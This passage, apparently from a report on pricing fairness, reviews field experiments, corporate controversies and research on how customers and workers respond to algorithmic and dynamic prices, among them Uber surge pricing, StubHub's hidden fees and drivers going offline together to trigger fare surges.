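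Until someone runs such a test, it is safer for a shop to assume that customers will hold it responsible. Sanfey's participants rejected $2 from a computer only a third as often as from a person. Suppose a designer applied that ratio to the 25 customers who would leave over a manager's $60 price. The system would calculate that about 8 of them would leave, a loss of $800 over the next year, and would raise the price to gain $2,000. If the customers blamed the shop, all 25 would leave, and the shop would lose $2,500 to gain that $2,000.

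## Field experiments with real customers and workers

A shop can find out whether charging $60 for a fan drives away 8 customers or 25 by trying the price. In a randomized field experiment, a firm chooses some customers or workers at random, treats them differently from the rest and compares what the groups do afterwards. Participants spend their own money or do a real job, and most don't know anyone is studying them. Online companies routinely run such experiments, which they call A/B tests. How much a test can reveal about retaliation depends on how long it runs, what it measures and whether the participants talk to each other.

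### Customers who later saw a lower price

Managers often tell researchers that they avoid varying prices for fear of antagonizing customers. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) tested whether antagonized customers cost a firm money. The experiment lasted 28 months and involved over 50,000 customers of a retailer that sold durable goods, mostly through mailed catalogs. The retailer usually kept prices high, with frequent small discounts and an occasional deep one.

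*How To Anger Your Best Customers* (2012), a blog post that quotes an account from Anderson's business school, describes the design. The retailer mailed two versions of a test catalog with 86 products. Both versions discounted the same 36 products, by an average of 34% in one and 62% in the other. Some recipients had already bought one of these products at a higher price. At the average discounts, a customer who had paid $100 would now see the same product for $66 or $38.

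Customers who had paid full price and then received the deep-discount version placed 14.8% fewer orders afterwards than those who received the other version. Many stopped ordering altogether, which Anderson and Simester call an apparent boycott. The retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most strongly, and average revenue from them fell by over $90. They also bought less of the retailer's other products. The boycott lasted until the end of the 28 months and lowered the firm's profit by about $155,000. Anderson and Simester then found the same reaction at another firm in a different product category.

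No customer in this experiment paid more than the usual price, so they have no grounds for complaint under dual entitlement, the norm that customers are owed their usual terms. Their reaction is closer to the regret Rotemberg describes. A designer who measured unfairness using only surveys about price increases would rate the deep-discount catalog as perfectly fair.

A test of the catalog that ended after a few weeks would have counted the orders for cheap products but missed most of the damage, because customers' anger shows up in the data only as orders they don't place later. A test that followed only the 36 discounted products would have missed the lost sales of everything else, however long it ran. Averages would also have hidden the problem, because $155,000 spread over 50,000 customers is about $3 each, or 11 cents a month, while the loss in revenue from each of the best customers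 was more than $90.

Averages can also combine opposite reactions from different groups of customers. In three earlier catalog experiments, Anderson and Simester found that deeper discounts increased later purchases by first-time customers but reduced those by established ones. A system that tested discounts mainly on new visitors would wrongly predict that deep discounts build loyalty among established customers too.

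Customers can also react badly to a price difference within one catalog. *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) analyzes a test in which a mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Women who needed the larger sizes appeared to think the extra charge unfair, and gross profit fell by 6% to 8%.

*Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* reports contrary evidence from a firm that tried several pricing schemes, some more responsive to demand than others. With the average price held constant, demand was higher when prices varied more, so any antagonism must have been weaker than the attraction of the low prices. The catalog customers had already paid, so the two results are compatible if this firm's customers could wait for a low price.

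### When a reported gain is really a loss

Suppose a shop raises a price by $5 for one purchase. Each customer would otherwise bring in $60 of profit margin over the following year, and everyone pays the extra $5 before deciding whether to come back. If a share *f* of them leaves, the shop's average gain per customer is

5 − 60*f*

which is zero when *f* is 1/12, or about 8.3%. The shop loses money once more than one customer in twelve leaves. A one-week test reports a gain of $5 each whatever *f* is, because nobody was due to return within the week.

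A much longer test can be wrong in the same way. Suppose one customer in eight leaves, and the $60 would have come from twelve monthly purchases with a $5 margin on each.

| Length of the test | Extra revenue per customer | Lost margin per customer | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $5.00 | $0.00 | +$5.00 |
| 2 months | $5.00 | $1.25 | +$3.75 |
| 6 months | $5.00 | $3.75 | +$1.25 |
| 8 months | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
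| 12 months | $5.00 | $7.50 | −$2.50 |

A retailer that ran this test for six months would still adopt the price rise. If customers bought only once a year, even an eleven-month test wouldn't help, because the retailer couldn't tell customers who had left from those who weren't yet due to buy again.

The result changes if the increase is permanent. When everyone who stays pays the extra $5 on each of the twelve later purchases as well, the shop breaks even at

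5 + 60(1 − *f*) = 60*f*

and about 54% of customers would have to leave before it lost money. Taking advantage of a heat wave is therefore a riskier way to use up goodwill than a lasting increase, even if customers find both equally unfair. The shop collects the extra money once but can lose a customer for years.

### Measuring reactions that take months

A company can measure a delayed reaction before it has fully developed. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) worked out how to do this for advertising in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They studied ads blindness and sightedness, which are changes in how likely users are to interact with the ads on a page of search results. Extra ads bring in money at once, but they are worse on average than the ads already there, and over time people look at and click on ads less.

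What people have learned is hard to separate from the immediate effect of the page they are viewing. To do this, researchers show one randomly chosen group the heavier load of ads for weeks. Then, on the same day, they show identical pages to that group and to a comparable group that has not had the heavier load. Any difference in clicks must come from what the first group learned. By repeating the comparison at intervals, researchers can plot the learned effect over time and estimate where it will level off.

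*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) credits Google with the first design for this purpose, the cookie-cookie-day method. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser. Google keeps some browsers in the heavy-ad group throughout and picks others anew each day, so one group always has almost no experience of the heavier ad load.

According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half because the studies showed that fewer ads earned less in the short term but more in the long term. People who ignore ads are probably bored rather than indignant, so this is evidence about how long to measure results and only indirectly about fairness. But the same design would work for prices. The fan shop could charge some customers $60 in July and others $40, then charge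 everyone $40 from September and compare how much the two groups buy.

That comparison has to include the people who buy nothing. Suppose 100 customers each spend $10 a week and 10 of them leave. The remaining 90 still spend $10 each, so revenue per active customer stays the same, but total revenue falls from $1,000 to $900. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* warns of this error in long-running tests, where clicks per active user can look stable while the number of users shrinks.

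Such reactions take different amounts of time to develop. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, cites Google's finding that learned effects were still growing after many weeks. It also cites a multi-year experiment at the streaming service Pandora, in which the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

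The practitioners in the review also gave a reason to favor short tests. They broadly agreed that an outcome's short-run value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-run value. They mostly judged a predictor by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run value would, for instance by getting the direction of the effect right. In Pandora's case, a two-month test could get the direction right but the size badly wrong. In the $5 example, it gets the direction wrong as well, because the gain comes before the loss.

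Short tests can also exaggerate the damage. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly set different base prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months. Customer numbers fell immediately after a price increase but then recovered. An optimizer using only data from the first days would have abandoned the increase before customers got used to it.

### A pay cut and a day's work

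Workers can retaliate against a pay cut on the day it happens. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010), in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, hired students to catalogue a library at a German university. Posters advertised a single six-hour job at a projected wage of €15 an hour. Just before the students began, a research assistant told some that they would get €10 and others €20. The assistant gave no reason, and no student asked for one. The job could not lead to further work, so students had no reason to work slowly in the hope of better pay next time.

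| Hourly wage | Workers | Average number of books entered | Share of entries without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 (cut) | 21 | 172.7 | 90.4% |
| €15 (as projected) | 25 | 219.4 | 84.4% |
| €20 (raise) | 22 | 218.6 | 87.7% |

The cut to €10 lowered output by 21%, and the gap remained significant in every quarter of the day. The raise had no effect on output. The €10 wage was still more than the roughly €8 that German universities usually paid student helpers, and close to what these students had earned in their previous jobs. The students seem to have compared their pay with the €15 on the poster, which suggests that an employer can create a reference wage just by announcing one.

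Slower workers made fewer mistakes, but multiplying the averages still gives a drop of about 16% in correct entries, from roughly 185 at €15 to 156 at €10. Kube and colleagues also found a significant drop when they analyzed only correct entries.

Even with this much retaliation, the wage cut lowered the library's labor cost per book. Six hours at €15 cost €90, or 41 cents a book, while six hours at €10 cost €60, or 35 cents a book. An optimizer told to minimize labor cost per book would therefore cut the wage, even if it predicted the workers' resentment perfectly. If it were instead told to maximize the value of the day's work minus wages, it would cut the wage only if entering a book was worth less than about 64 cents, because the cut saves €30 and loses about 47 books. Under either objective, it would never choose the raise, which cost another €30 and produced no extra output.

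A longer job would give workers more ways to respond, such as quitting or warning other applicants. It would also give them self-interested reasons to work less, which is why Kube and colleagues chose a one-day job. Their result isolates resentment well but provides little evidence of what a pay cut costs a firm over a year.

### A price rise that customers thought unfair and accepted

If customers follow dual entitlement, a firm that raises its prices should do best by explaining that its costs have gone up. Damavandi, Antia and Kopalle tested this at a Canadian self-storage company (*Cushioning the Blow*, *Journal of Marketing*, published online May 2026). Over ten months, the company raised customers' prices by 5% or 15%. Each customer received a randomly chosen notice that either gave no reason or gave one of three true reasons, which were higher operating costs, planned improvements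 in quality, and market conditions such as strong demand and few competitors.

Subscription Insider's *The Reason You Give for a Price Increase Can Affect Churn* (2026) reports that a market-based explanation for a price increase reduced customer departures by 29.5% compared with giving no reason. Explanations based on cost and quality did about as well as giving no reason.

Customers' behavior looks like the reverse of what dual entitlement predicts, but their opinions had changed less than it suggests. The three researchers write in Inside Retail's *Shoppers are more skeptical about companies’ justifications for price hikes* that customers still saw the market explanation as relatively unfair. They stayed because that explanation led them to expect that another storage unit would be hard to find. The cost explanation may have failed because, after years of inflation, customers had heard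 it from every company and took it for an excuse.

Damavandi's thesis, also titled *Cushioning the Blow*, gives more detail on the experiment, which involved 1,655 customers in 15 experimental groups. The effects varied with how many alternatives customers had and how far they lived from their unit, which is the evidence for the explanation based on the trouble of switching. With about 110 people per group on average, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the cost explanation. Storage is also an unusual product because leaving means moving furniture, so a grocer that announced it had few competitors might just annoy people.

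A difference of this size can determine whether a price rise is profitable. In the one-purchase example, if 10% of customers leave, the shop loses $6 in future margin to gain $5. If a message about scarcity reduces departures by 29.5%, about 7% leave and the loss falls to $4.23. The price rise then earns 77 cents per customer, although customers think no better of the shop than before. The storage company told its customers the truth, but a system rewarded only for keeping customers would have the same incentive to send the message even where competitors were plentiful.

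### Fees hidden until checkout

Some practices that customers dislike raise revenue without a measurable loss of customers. StubHub, a ticket resale website, used to include all fees in its listed prices. For roughly ten days in August 2015, it showed a random half of its American visitors the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the results for several million users.

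Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, partly because they chose better seats. Hidden fees raise spending because people choose a ticket at the lower price and many then don't bother to choose again. In the hidden-fee group, 28% of visitors to an event page selected a ticket, compared with 24% in the other group. Many turned back when the full price appeared, and only 19% of those who reached the last page completed the purchase, compared with 33% in the other group, but enough did for sales to rise.

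Hiding the fees still increased revenue by 15% among people with at least ten earlier visits, so experience protected them only a little. According to Blake and colleagues, in an experiment with over 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain, hiding a surcharge for 3D films led more people to start buying but also more to give up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out.

The data show no sign that StubHub's buyers punished the company afterwards. Over the next twelve months, buyers from the hidden-fee group were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site. The researchers could also follow customers who had been logged in before the test, whether or not they bought anything, and among these customers the two groups' return rates did not differ significantly.

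These figures are weaker evidence about the long run than they appear. On September 1 StubHub moved the whole site to hidden fees, so both groups had the same experience for the rest of the year. The comparison therefore measures the lasting effect of ten extra days of hidden fees, not of a year of them. If hidden fees slowly drove people away, both groups would have lost customers and the comparison would not show it. Blake and colleagues also point out that people who bought a ticket learned whether the site was reliable, which may have brought them back despite the fees.

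The government did respond, but it took a decade. Since May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission has required ticket sellers to show the full price. Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026) reports that in April 2026 StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had failed to do so. No practical test would run that long. A longer test might not have changed StubHub's decision anyway, because other ticket sites also hid their fees and the rule would probably have come even if StubHub had not hidden its own.

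### When customers in a test compare prices

An A/B test relies on each group being unaffected by what happens to the other, which isn't the case when customers compare prices. Suppose the fan shop charges 100 customers $40 and another 100 customers $60. Ten of those charged $60 leave because of the price itself, and eight more leave when they hear that others paid $40. The test result would be 18 departures at $60, although only 10 people would have left if everyone had paid that price. Comparing prices may also raise sales at $40, distorting the result further, since people in Leibbrandt's experiment bought more readily when they knew that someone else was paying more.

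Anger that spreads to both groups causes the opposite error. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the shop raises prices in heat waves, and five customers in each group leave in disgust. The $60 group has now lost 15 people and the $40 group 5. The test measures a loss of 10 customers, the difference between the groups, but the shop has lost 20 because of the policy. A small trial may affect too few people to attract a reporter, so this loss may not appear until the shop adopts the policy for everyone.

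Experimenters try to keep participants from finding out that others were treated differently, either by keeping them apart or by giving the same treatment to everyone who might compare. Kube and colleagues had each day's three workers arrive at different times and put them in separate rooms. Xu set prices separately for each vending machine, so two people at the same machine saw the same price.

StubHub's test had a related problem, because both groups were buying from one stock of tickets. If hidden fees only made people buy sooner, those buyers would have taken tickets that the other group might have bought later, and this would have looked like extra demand. People who used both a phone and a laptop could also end up in both groups. An earlier StubHub experiment in 2012 avoided these problems by assigning whole events to show full prices from the start or not. The company randomly chose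 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches to show full prices, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches.

That agrees with the 2015 result but is much less certain, because it comes from 99 matches rather than several million users. If the way StubHub displayed its fees had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still have appeared by chance about 8% of the time. Assigning whole matches also didn't fully separate the groups, since a buyer who thought one match looked expensive could choose another whose fees were still hidden.

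## Pricing controversies at companies

Even a small price test can become news if customers compare what they paid. In early September 2000, regulars on a DVD discussion site noticed that Amazon was quoting them different prices for the same films. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test* describes a man who ordered *Titus* for $24.49 and saw it listed at $26.24 a week later. When he deleted the cookies that identified him as a regular customer, the price dropped to $22.74. Several people concluded that Amazon charged its loyal customers more, and one wrote, "I will never buy another thing from those guys!!!"

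Amazon (2000) said that it had instead assigned discounts of 20% to 40% at random on 68 titles over five days, to find out how much lower prices affect sales. The prices of *Titus* fit this account. They match discounts of 30%, 25% and 35% from a list price of $34.98, and a shopper who deleted his cookies would look like a new visitor, who might get a different discount. But a University of Michigan researcher had seen Amazon's prices vary at least a month earlier, so this may not have been the only test that summer.

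Customers were apparently wrong about the loyalty penalty, but a random price difference still breaks the norm that everyone should pay the same price at the same time. Amazon made the problem worse by keeping the tests secret. Jeff Bezos, who ran the company, told CBS News that it had not planned to tell customers about them.

Amazon refunded an average of $3.10 to 6,896 customers, about $21,400 in total. It also promised that after any future test, every buyer of a test item would get the lowest price tested. A company can still learn from such a test if shoppers decide based on the price they see and don't count on a refund. Amazon published no figure for customers who left, so the only cost on record is the refunds, a trivial amount for a company with 23 million customers.

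### Practices that customers feared

The year before, according to the Los Angeles Times, Coca-Cola was reported to be testing a vending machine that charged more in hot weather. Its chairman, Doug Ivester, told a Brazilian magazine that this would be fair because people want a cold drink more in the heat. Customers objected fiercely, though they never had a chance to use the machine, and the company denied that it would ever sell drinks this way. Ivester lost his job that December, which some people attributed partly to the episode.

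The hamburger chain Wendy's faced a similar controversy after its chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors in February 2024 that it would spend $20 million on digital menu boards for company-owned American restaurants. The boards were meant to increase sales and make orders more accurate. Nation's Restaurant News quotes him saying that Wendy's would start testing "dynamic pricing" as early as 2025, along with menu changes made by AI. Reporters compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing, and people called for a boycott. The Conversation's *Wendy's surge pricing mess looks like a case study in stakeholder conflict* recounts that Burger King ran a promotion called "No urge to surge".

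Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Wendy's faces backlash after 'surge pricing' reports, denies claims* quotes a February 26 statement in which Wendy's confirmed that it would test dynamic pricing. Soon afterwards, the company said that it had no plans to raise prices at busy times and that its menu boards could make it easier to offer discounts at slow ones. No customer paid a surge price. The two plans can produce the same prices, since a $5 burger that goes up to $6 at lunchtime costs the same as a $6 burger with a dollar off outside lunchtime. But people who think of $5 as the usual price will see the lunchtime price as a penalty, as in the Canadian survey question about the car dealer.

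The boycott's effect on sales is unclear. Wendy's (2024) reported that sales at established American restaurants grew 0.6% in the first quarter, compared with 7.2% a year earlier, and that its own restaurants had fewer customers. But the story broke only five weeks before the quarter ended, and the company gave no reason for the drop. A month-long offer of $1 burgers could also have hidden some of the damage. Net income rose 5.5%, and the share price hardly moved.

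Fans of the band Oasis had good reason to be angry in 2024. Ticketmaster first advertised tickets for the reunion tour at £148.50. After hours in an online queue, some fans had minutes to decide whether to pay more than £350, according to News Sniffer's *Ticketmaster forced to change how it advertises tickets after Oasis row*. The Competition and Markets Authority investigated and found no evidence that an algorithm was raising prices as demand grew, as many fans had assumed.

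It objected to two other practices, which Taylor Wessing (2025) summarizes. Ticketmaster sold standing tickets at two prices and moved to the higher one when the cheaper tickets ran out, without telling people in the queue. It also sold "platinum" tickets for 2.5 times the standard price with no extra benefits. Ticketmaster promised clearer information without admitting wrongdoing, and it stopped using the platinum label in Britain. A fan who waits for hours expecting one price and then finds a higher one has lost that time whether or not an algorithm set the prices, so a ban on pricing algorithms would not have resolved the grievance.

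Fears about pricing turned to AI in 2025, and *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) mentions two American examples. Lawmakers worried that Delta Air Lines would use AI to raise each passenger's fare to that person's "pain point". Delta assured them that it would not use AI to personalize fares, though it could still use AI to set fares that are the same for everyone. On the grocery-delivery service Instacart, researchers found that different customers saw different prices for the same product from the same store at the same time. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, much as Amazon had said 25 years earlier. It ended the tests in December 2025.

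Some of these fears may be exaggerated, even where companies personalize prices. The Week's *Retail* (2026) quotes Mary Sullivan of *The Wall Street Journal* on a University of Chicago field experiment in which 60% of customers received individual offers below the old uniform price. This result counters the worry that personalized prices are simply higher prices, but it doesn't address the objection some people have to paying more than their neighbours. Only 32% of American consumers trust retailers to offer fair prices.

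FIFA, football's governing body, openly changed ticket prices for the 2026 World Cup with demand, so the public was right that it used dynamic pricing. Supporters' groups protested that ordinary fans could not afford to go. In December 2025 FIFA added a limited number of $60 tickets for every match. Because it had a monopoly on the event, it could make this small concession and keep dynamic pricing for the rest.

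### Uber during the Sydney siege

On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Uber's fares reportedly quadrupled as people hurried to leave the district (CNNMoney, 2014). A spokesperson first defended the increase, saying that surge pricing stayed on only to bring more drivers into the area. Customers were furious and accused the company of exploiting a terrorist attack. Uber backed down within an hour of its first message.

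In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) writes on Uber's behalf that surge pricing had started automatically and that not stopping it at once was "the wrong decision". Uber then made rides out of the district free and refunded the higher fares people had paid earlier in the day. Curran insists that the company wanted only to get people out safely. That may well be true, but the algorithm would have raised fares just the same for a company that wanted to profit from the siege. It responded to the number of people who wanted a ride and had no information about why they wanted one.

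Uber should have anticipated the problem, because its fares had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After that drew criticism, the company said it would cap prices in emergencies, but The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work and how ethical is it?* notes that it did not apply this policy in Sydney. Uber already knew that its pricing objective was incomplete, and the correction depended on the right person at the company recognizing an emergency.

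After Sydney, Uber promised a global policy for emergencies, but fares kept surging in later ones. Fortune (2017) reported that during the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber switched off surge pricing nearly an hour after the attack began and refunded riders in the area. After a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station, fares on Uber and its competitor Lyft rose before both companies turned off surge pricing there, according to Fortune (2022). A person can override the algorithm only after learning what has happened, and by then some people have already seen the higher fare and posted it online.

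Turning off surge pricing can also offend people. In January 2017, taxi drivers at Kennedy Airport in New York stopped work for an hour to protest President Trump's travel ban. Uber turned off surge pricing at the airport, and a spokesman told Fortune (2017) that it had done so to avoid profiting from the protest. Many people thought Uber was undermining the strike, and #deleteuber spread on Twitter. When Uber prepared to sell shares in 2019, it told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using its service within days.

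That is the largest customer loss on record in any of these cases, and it followed a decision to keep prices down. A rule against surge pricing in emergencies would not have prevented the loss and might have caused it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's objection to giving machines a list of norms applies here, because a cheap ride that is decent during a siege can be objectionable during a strike. Uber's figure doesn't show how many of those customers later came back.

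### The case for surge pricing

Some evidence supports Uber's first defense in Sydney, that higher fares attract drivers. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two busy nights in New York. On one of them, in March 2015, Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden, and afterwards up to four times as many people as usual opened the Uber app nearby. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times the normal level. The number of drivers in the area roughly doubled at its peak, while some riders responded to the price by waiting or finding another way home. Those who requested a ride waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a trip did not fall.

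On New Year's Eve a few months before, surge pricing broke down across the city for 26 minutes, starting at 1:24 a.m. Fares immediately dropped from 2.7 times the normal level to normal. Riders quickly took all the free cars, waits grew much longer, and most people who requested a ride did not get one. The failure was accidental, so it comes close to an experiment in charging normal fares on the busiest night of the year.

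Two of the three authors worked for Uber, and their study covers only two nights. They concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they knew when it would end, with or without higher fares. Better evidence on whether higher fares attract drivers comes from *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, which examines an outage that hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities. The paper estimates that seeing the map explains between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. That range is wide, but drivers who could see higher fares did move toward them.

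Fares that are too low at busy times can also waste the time of drivers who are already working, as Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018) describe in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*. When demand uses up the idle cars nearby, the app has to send cars from further away. Suppose an average trip takes 12 minutes. A driver who needs 3 minutes to reach each passenger can complete four trips an hour, but one who needs 18 minutes can complete only two. The same drivers then serve half as many people and earn less, so some go home, which makes the shortage worse. A higher price prevents this by reducing requests until cars are close to passengers again. Castillo and colleagues expect that a company banned from using surge pricing would charge high fares all the time.

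Riders' gains are harder to measure. *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* cites an estimate by Cohen and colleagues (2016) that each dollar spent on UberX, Uber's standard service, gave riders another $1.60 in benefit, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. The researchers used surge prices to see how many people still wanted a ride as the price rose. Their estimate measures the value of having the service at all, so it provides little evidence about whether surge pricing is better than a fixed fare.

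Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, makes that comparison by using Uber's data to model a market in which the company sets a single fare level instead. For every $100 that riders spend, surge pricing leaves them $3.57 better off, while drivers lose $0.98 and Uber loses $0.50 in current profit. Riders at all income levels gain, which weakens the objection that surge pricing reserves cars for the rich. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. These amounts depend on the model, and in an earlier draft Castillo (2020) put the riders' gain at $5.25.

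If the estimate of Uber's small loss is right, the company was using surge pricing partly for something other than current profit, perhaps to attract riders who would pay for trips later. A company that can vary its fares can always choose not to, so a system that maximized only current profit should never earn less with surge pricing than with a single fare. Uber's customers in Sydney assumed the price was due to greed, but this evidence suggests that the algorithm gave up some current profit.

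But an average gain over many ordinary trips doesn't show what a company should charge people fleeing a gunman. At the usual fare, though, there may be too few cars and some people will be stranded, as on New Year's Eve. Uber could have charged riders the usual fare and paid drivers extra out of its own funds. That would still have attracted drivers, but it would not have reduced the number of requests. An algorithm that links what riders pay to what drivers earn can't raise drivers' pay without raising fares.

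### Drivers' pay after Uber separated it from fares

Uber later broke that link, and many drivers disliked the results. In Britain it had taken a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and then 25%, so a driver earned more whenever a rider paid more. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London and began calculating the fare and the driver's pay separately. It also removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

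Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data that 258 drivers had requested and shared. British law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table compares inflation-adjusted pay in the years before and after the change.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
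|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding time spent waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Uber said that its share had remained stable, and its average share per trip supports this. But Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38% from its level in 2020 to early 2022. Both can be true because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Drivers earned less per minute on trips with higher fares.

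This weakens the argument that Uber used in Sydney. When drivers received a fixed share of the fare, a higher fare also raised their pay. If the company can keep the extra money, a higher fare still discourages riders but won't necessarily attract more drivers.

Of 114 drivers whose data covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could eventually learn the new pattern.

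The study doesn't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers also blamed an influx of new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits, and people with complaints against Uber were probably more likely to volunteer their data. The change in how Uber splits each fare follows more directly from the new system, and it is also the change drivers are most likely to consider unfair. They had regarded 75% of each fare as their share, but one found that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

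American drivers have also pooled their records. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that labor organizers used while campaigning for a bill. In 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, riders paid an average of $24.71 and Uber kept $7.44, about 30%. These drivers distrusted the system and responded by gathering evidence for lawmakers, which measures of rides or revenue would not have shown.

### Drivers who switch off their apps

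Some drivers went further and manipulated the pricing algorithm to raise fares. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* reported in 2019 that 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush in a parking lot outside a Washington airport. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it. Youn (2019) recounts in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* that one driver told the station they knew when the planes landed and went offline five minutes before. Nearly all the drivers complained about low pay, and one accused Uber of taking 35% to 40% of the fare. Lyft threatened to remove drivers who manipulated fares.

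Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, worked out when the tactic pays. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of between one and two customers. The fare rises with the shortage the software detects, and a driver who stays online gets a customer first. The table shows what one driver earns on average in this model with a $10 base fare and a surge fee of up to $10, assuming that no customers give up because of the price.

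| Average number of customers | This driver | If the other stays online | If the other goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Stays online | $6.00 | $11.67 |
| 1.2 | Goes offline | $2.33 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | Stays online | $9.00 | $14.44 |
| 1.8 | Goes offline | $11.56 | $18.00 |

With 1.2 customers, a driver gains by going offline only if the other driver does too, so they need to trust each other. Waiting together in a parking lot probably helps. With 1.8 customers, each driver does better by going offline whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. When customers give up sooner on an expensive ride, the tactic is riskier and works in fewer situations.

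To see how common this might be, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes around the world in 2019. Several places, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, had repeated short surges in the evening like those at the Washington airport. The researchers could not see whether drivers were going offline, so they inferred it from the pattern of prices.

This was only partly retaliation. The drivers felt cheated, but the incentive shown in the table doesn't depend on resentment, and contented drivers would have it too. Their grievance may have made the action easier to organize and justify. The company had built its algorithm on the assumption that the number of drivers online reflects how many are available to work. Once drivers understood how the algorithm used that number, they could control it. Passengers, who had done nothing to the drivers, paid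 for the result.

### Companies that kept dynamic pricing, and a grocer that avoided surges

A list of controversies is a poor guide to how often unfair prices backfire. Suppose 1,000 companies raise prices at busy times, and ten of them apologize after customers revolt. Someone who read only the news would conclude that the practice always ends in an apology, though only 1% of the companies apologized. The cases can still show which norm people thought a company had broken, because people said so, and how quickly they noticed.

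An apology shows that executives feared losing money or wanted the news coverage to end, not that the company had lost any money. Uber apologized in Sydney but kept using surge pricing there and elsewhere, and airlines have kept varying their fares. Customers in both industries often can't wait for a better price. Amazon and Wendy's quickly backed away from practices that had so far been worth little to them, so their retreats are weak evidence of how much money the criticism cost them.

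A company that never had a scandal offers better evidence of how sellers normally behave. Electronic shelf labels let a grocer change prices throughout a store in moments, and several American politicians warned that the labels would bring surge pricing to food. Robert Sanders, Ioannis Stamatopoulos and Robert Bray looked for brief, otherwise unexplained price increases in more than 180 million price records from 114 stores of an unnamed American chain, which introduced the labels gradually from October 2022. According to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025), such increases affected about one product in 20,000 before the labels arrived, and the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points afterward. Newsday quotes the researchers' conclusion that there was "virtually no surge pricing" before or after the change.

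ABC News describes social media posts falsely implying that Walmart's electronic labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, replied that the labels are not used to raise prices based on the weather, the time of day or the shopper: "We price the product, not the person." A grocer can evidently lose trust over electronic labels that do little more than save staff from replacing paper ones.

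Stamatopoulos thinks that grocers avoid surges because they earn their money from a customer's whole basket over many years, and one resented price could send that customer to a competitor. If so, this chain was already protecting its customers' goodwill for the sake of profit, as the economist in the fan example would predict. But the study measured prices, not the reasons for them, and the chain may have had no system that could react to a hot afternoon in one town. It set prices for all its stores together and planned most discounts in advance with manufacturers. If the chain held back to keep customers loyal, it would set a new pricing algorithm to do the same, but it might not think to if it had merely lacked the software.

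## Laws and regulators' responses to algorithmic prices

A grocery shopper who resents one price can do all her shopping at a competitor, but not if every shop within reach sets prices the same way, and she won't think to switch if she can't see that her neighbour paid less. A law is slower than a boycott, but it can punish sellers whom no single customer can hurt. Legislators in at least 30 American states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to ABC News. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-based pricing, and three states that enacted broad laws that year (Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey).

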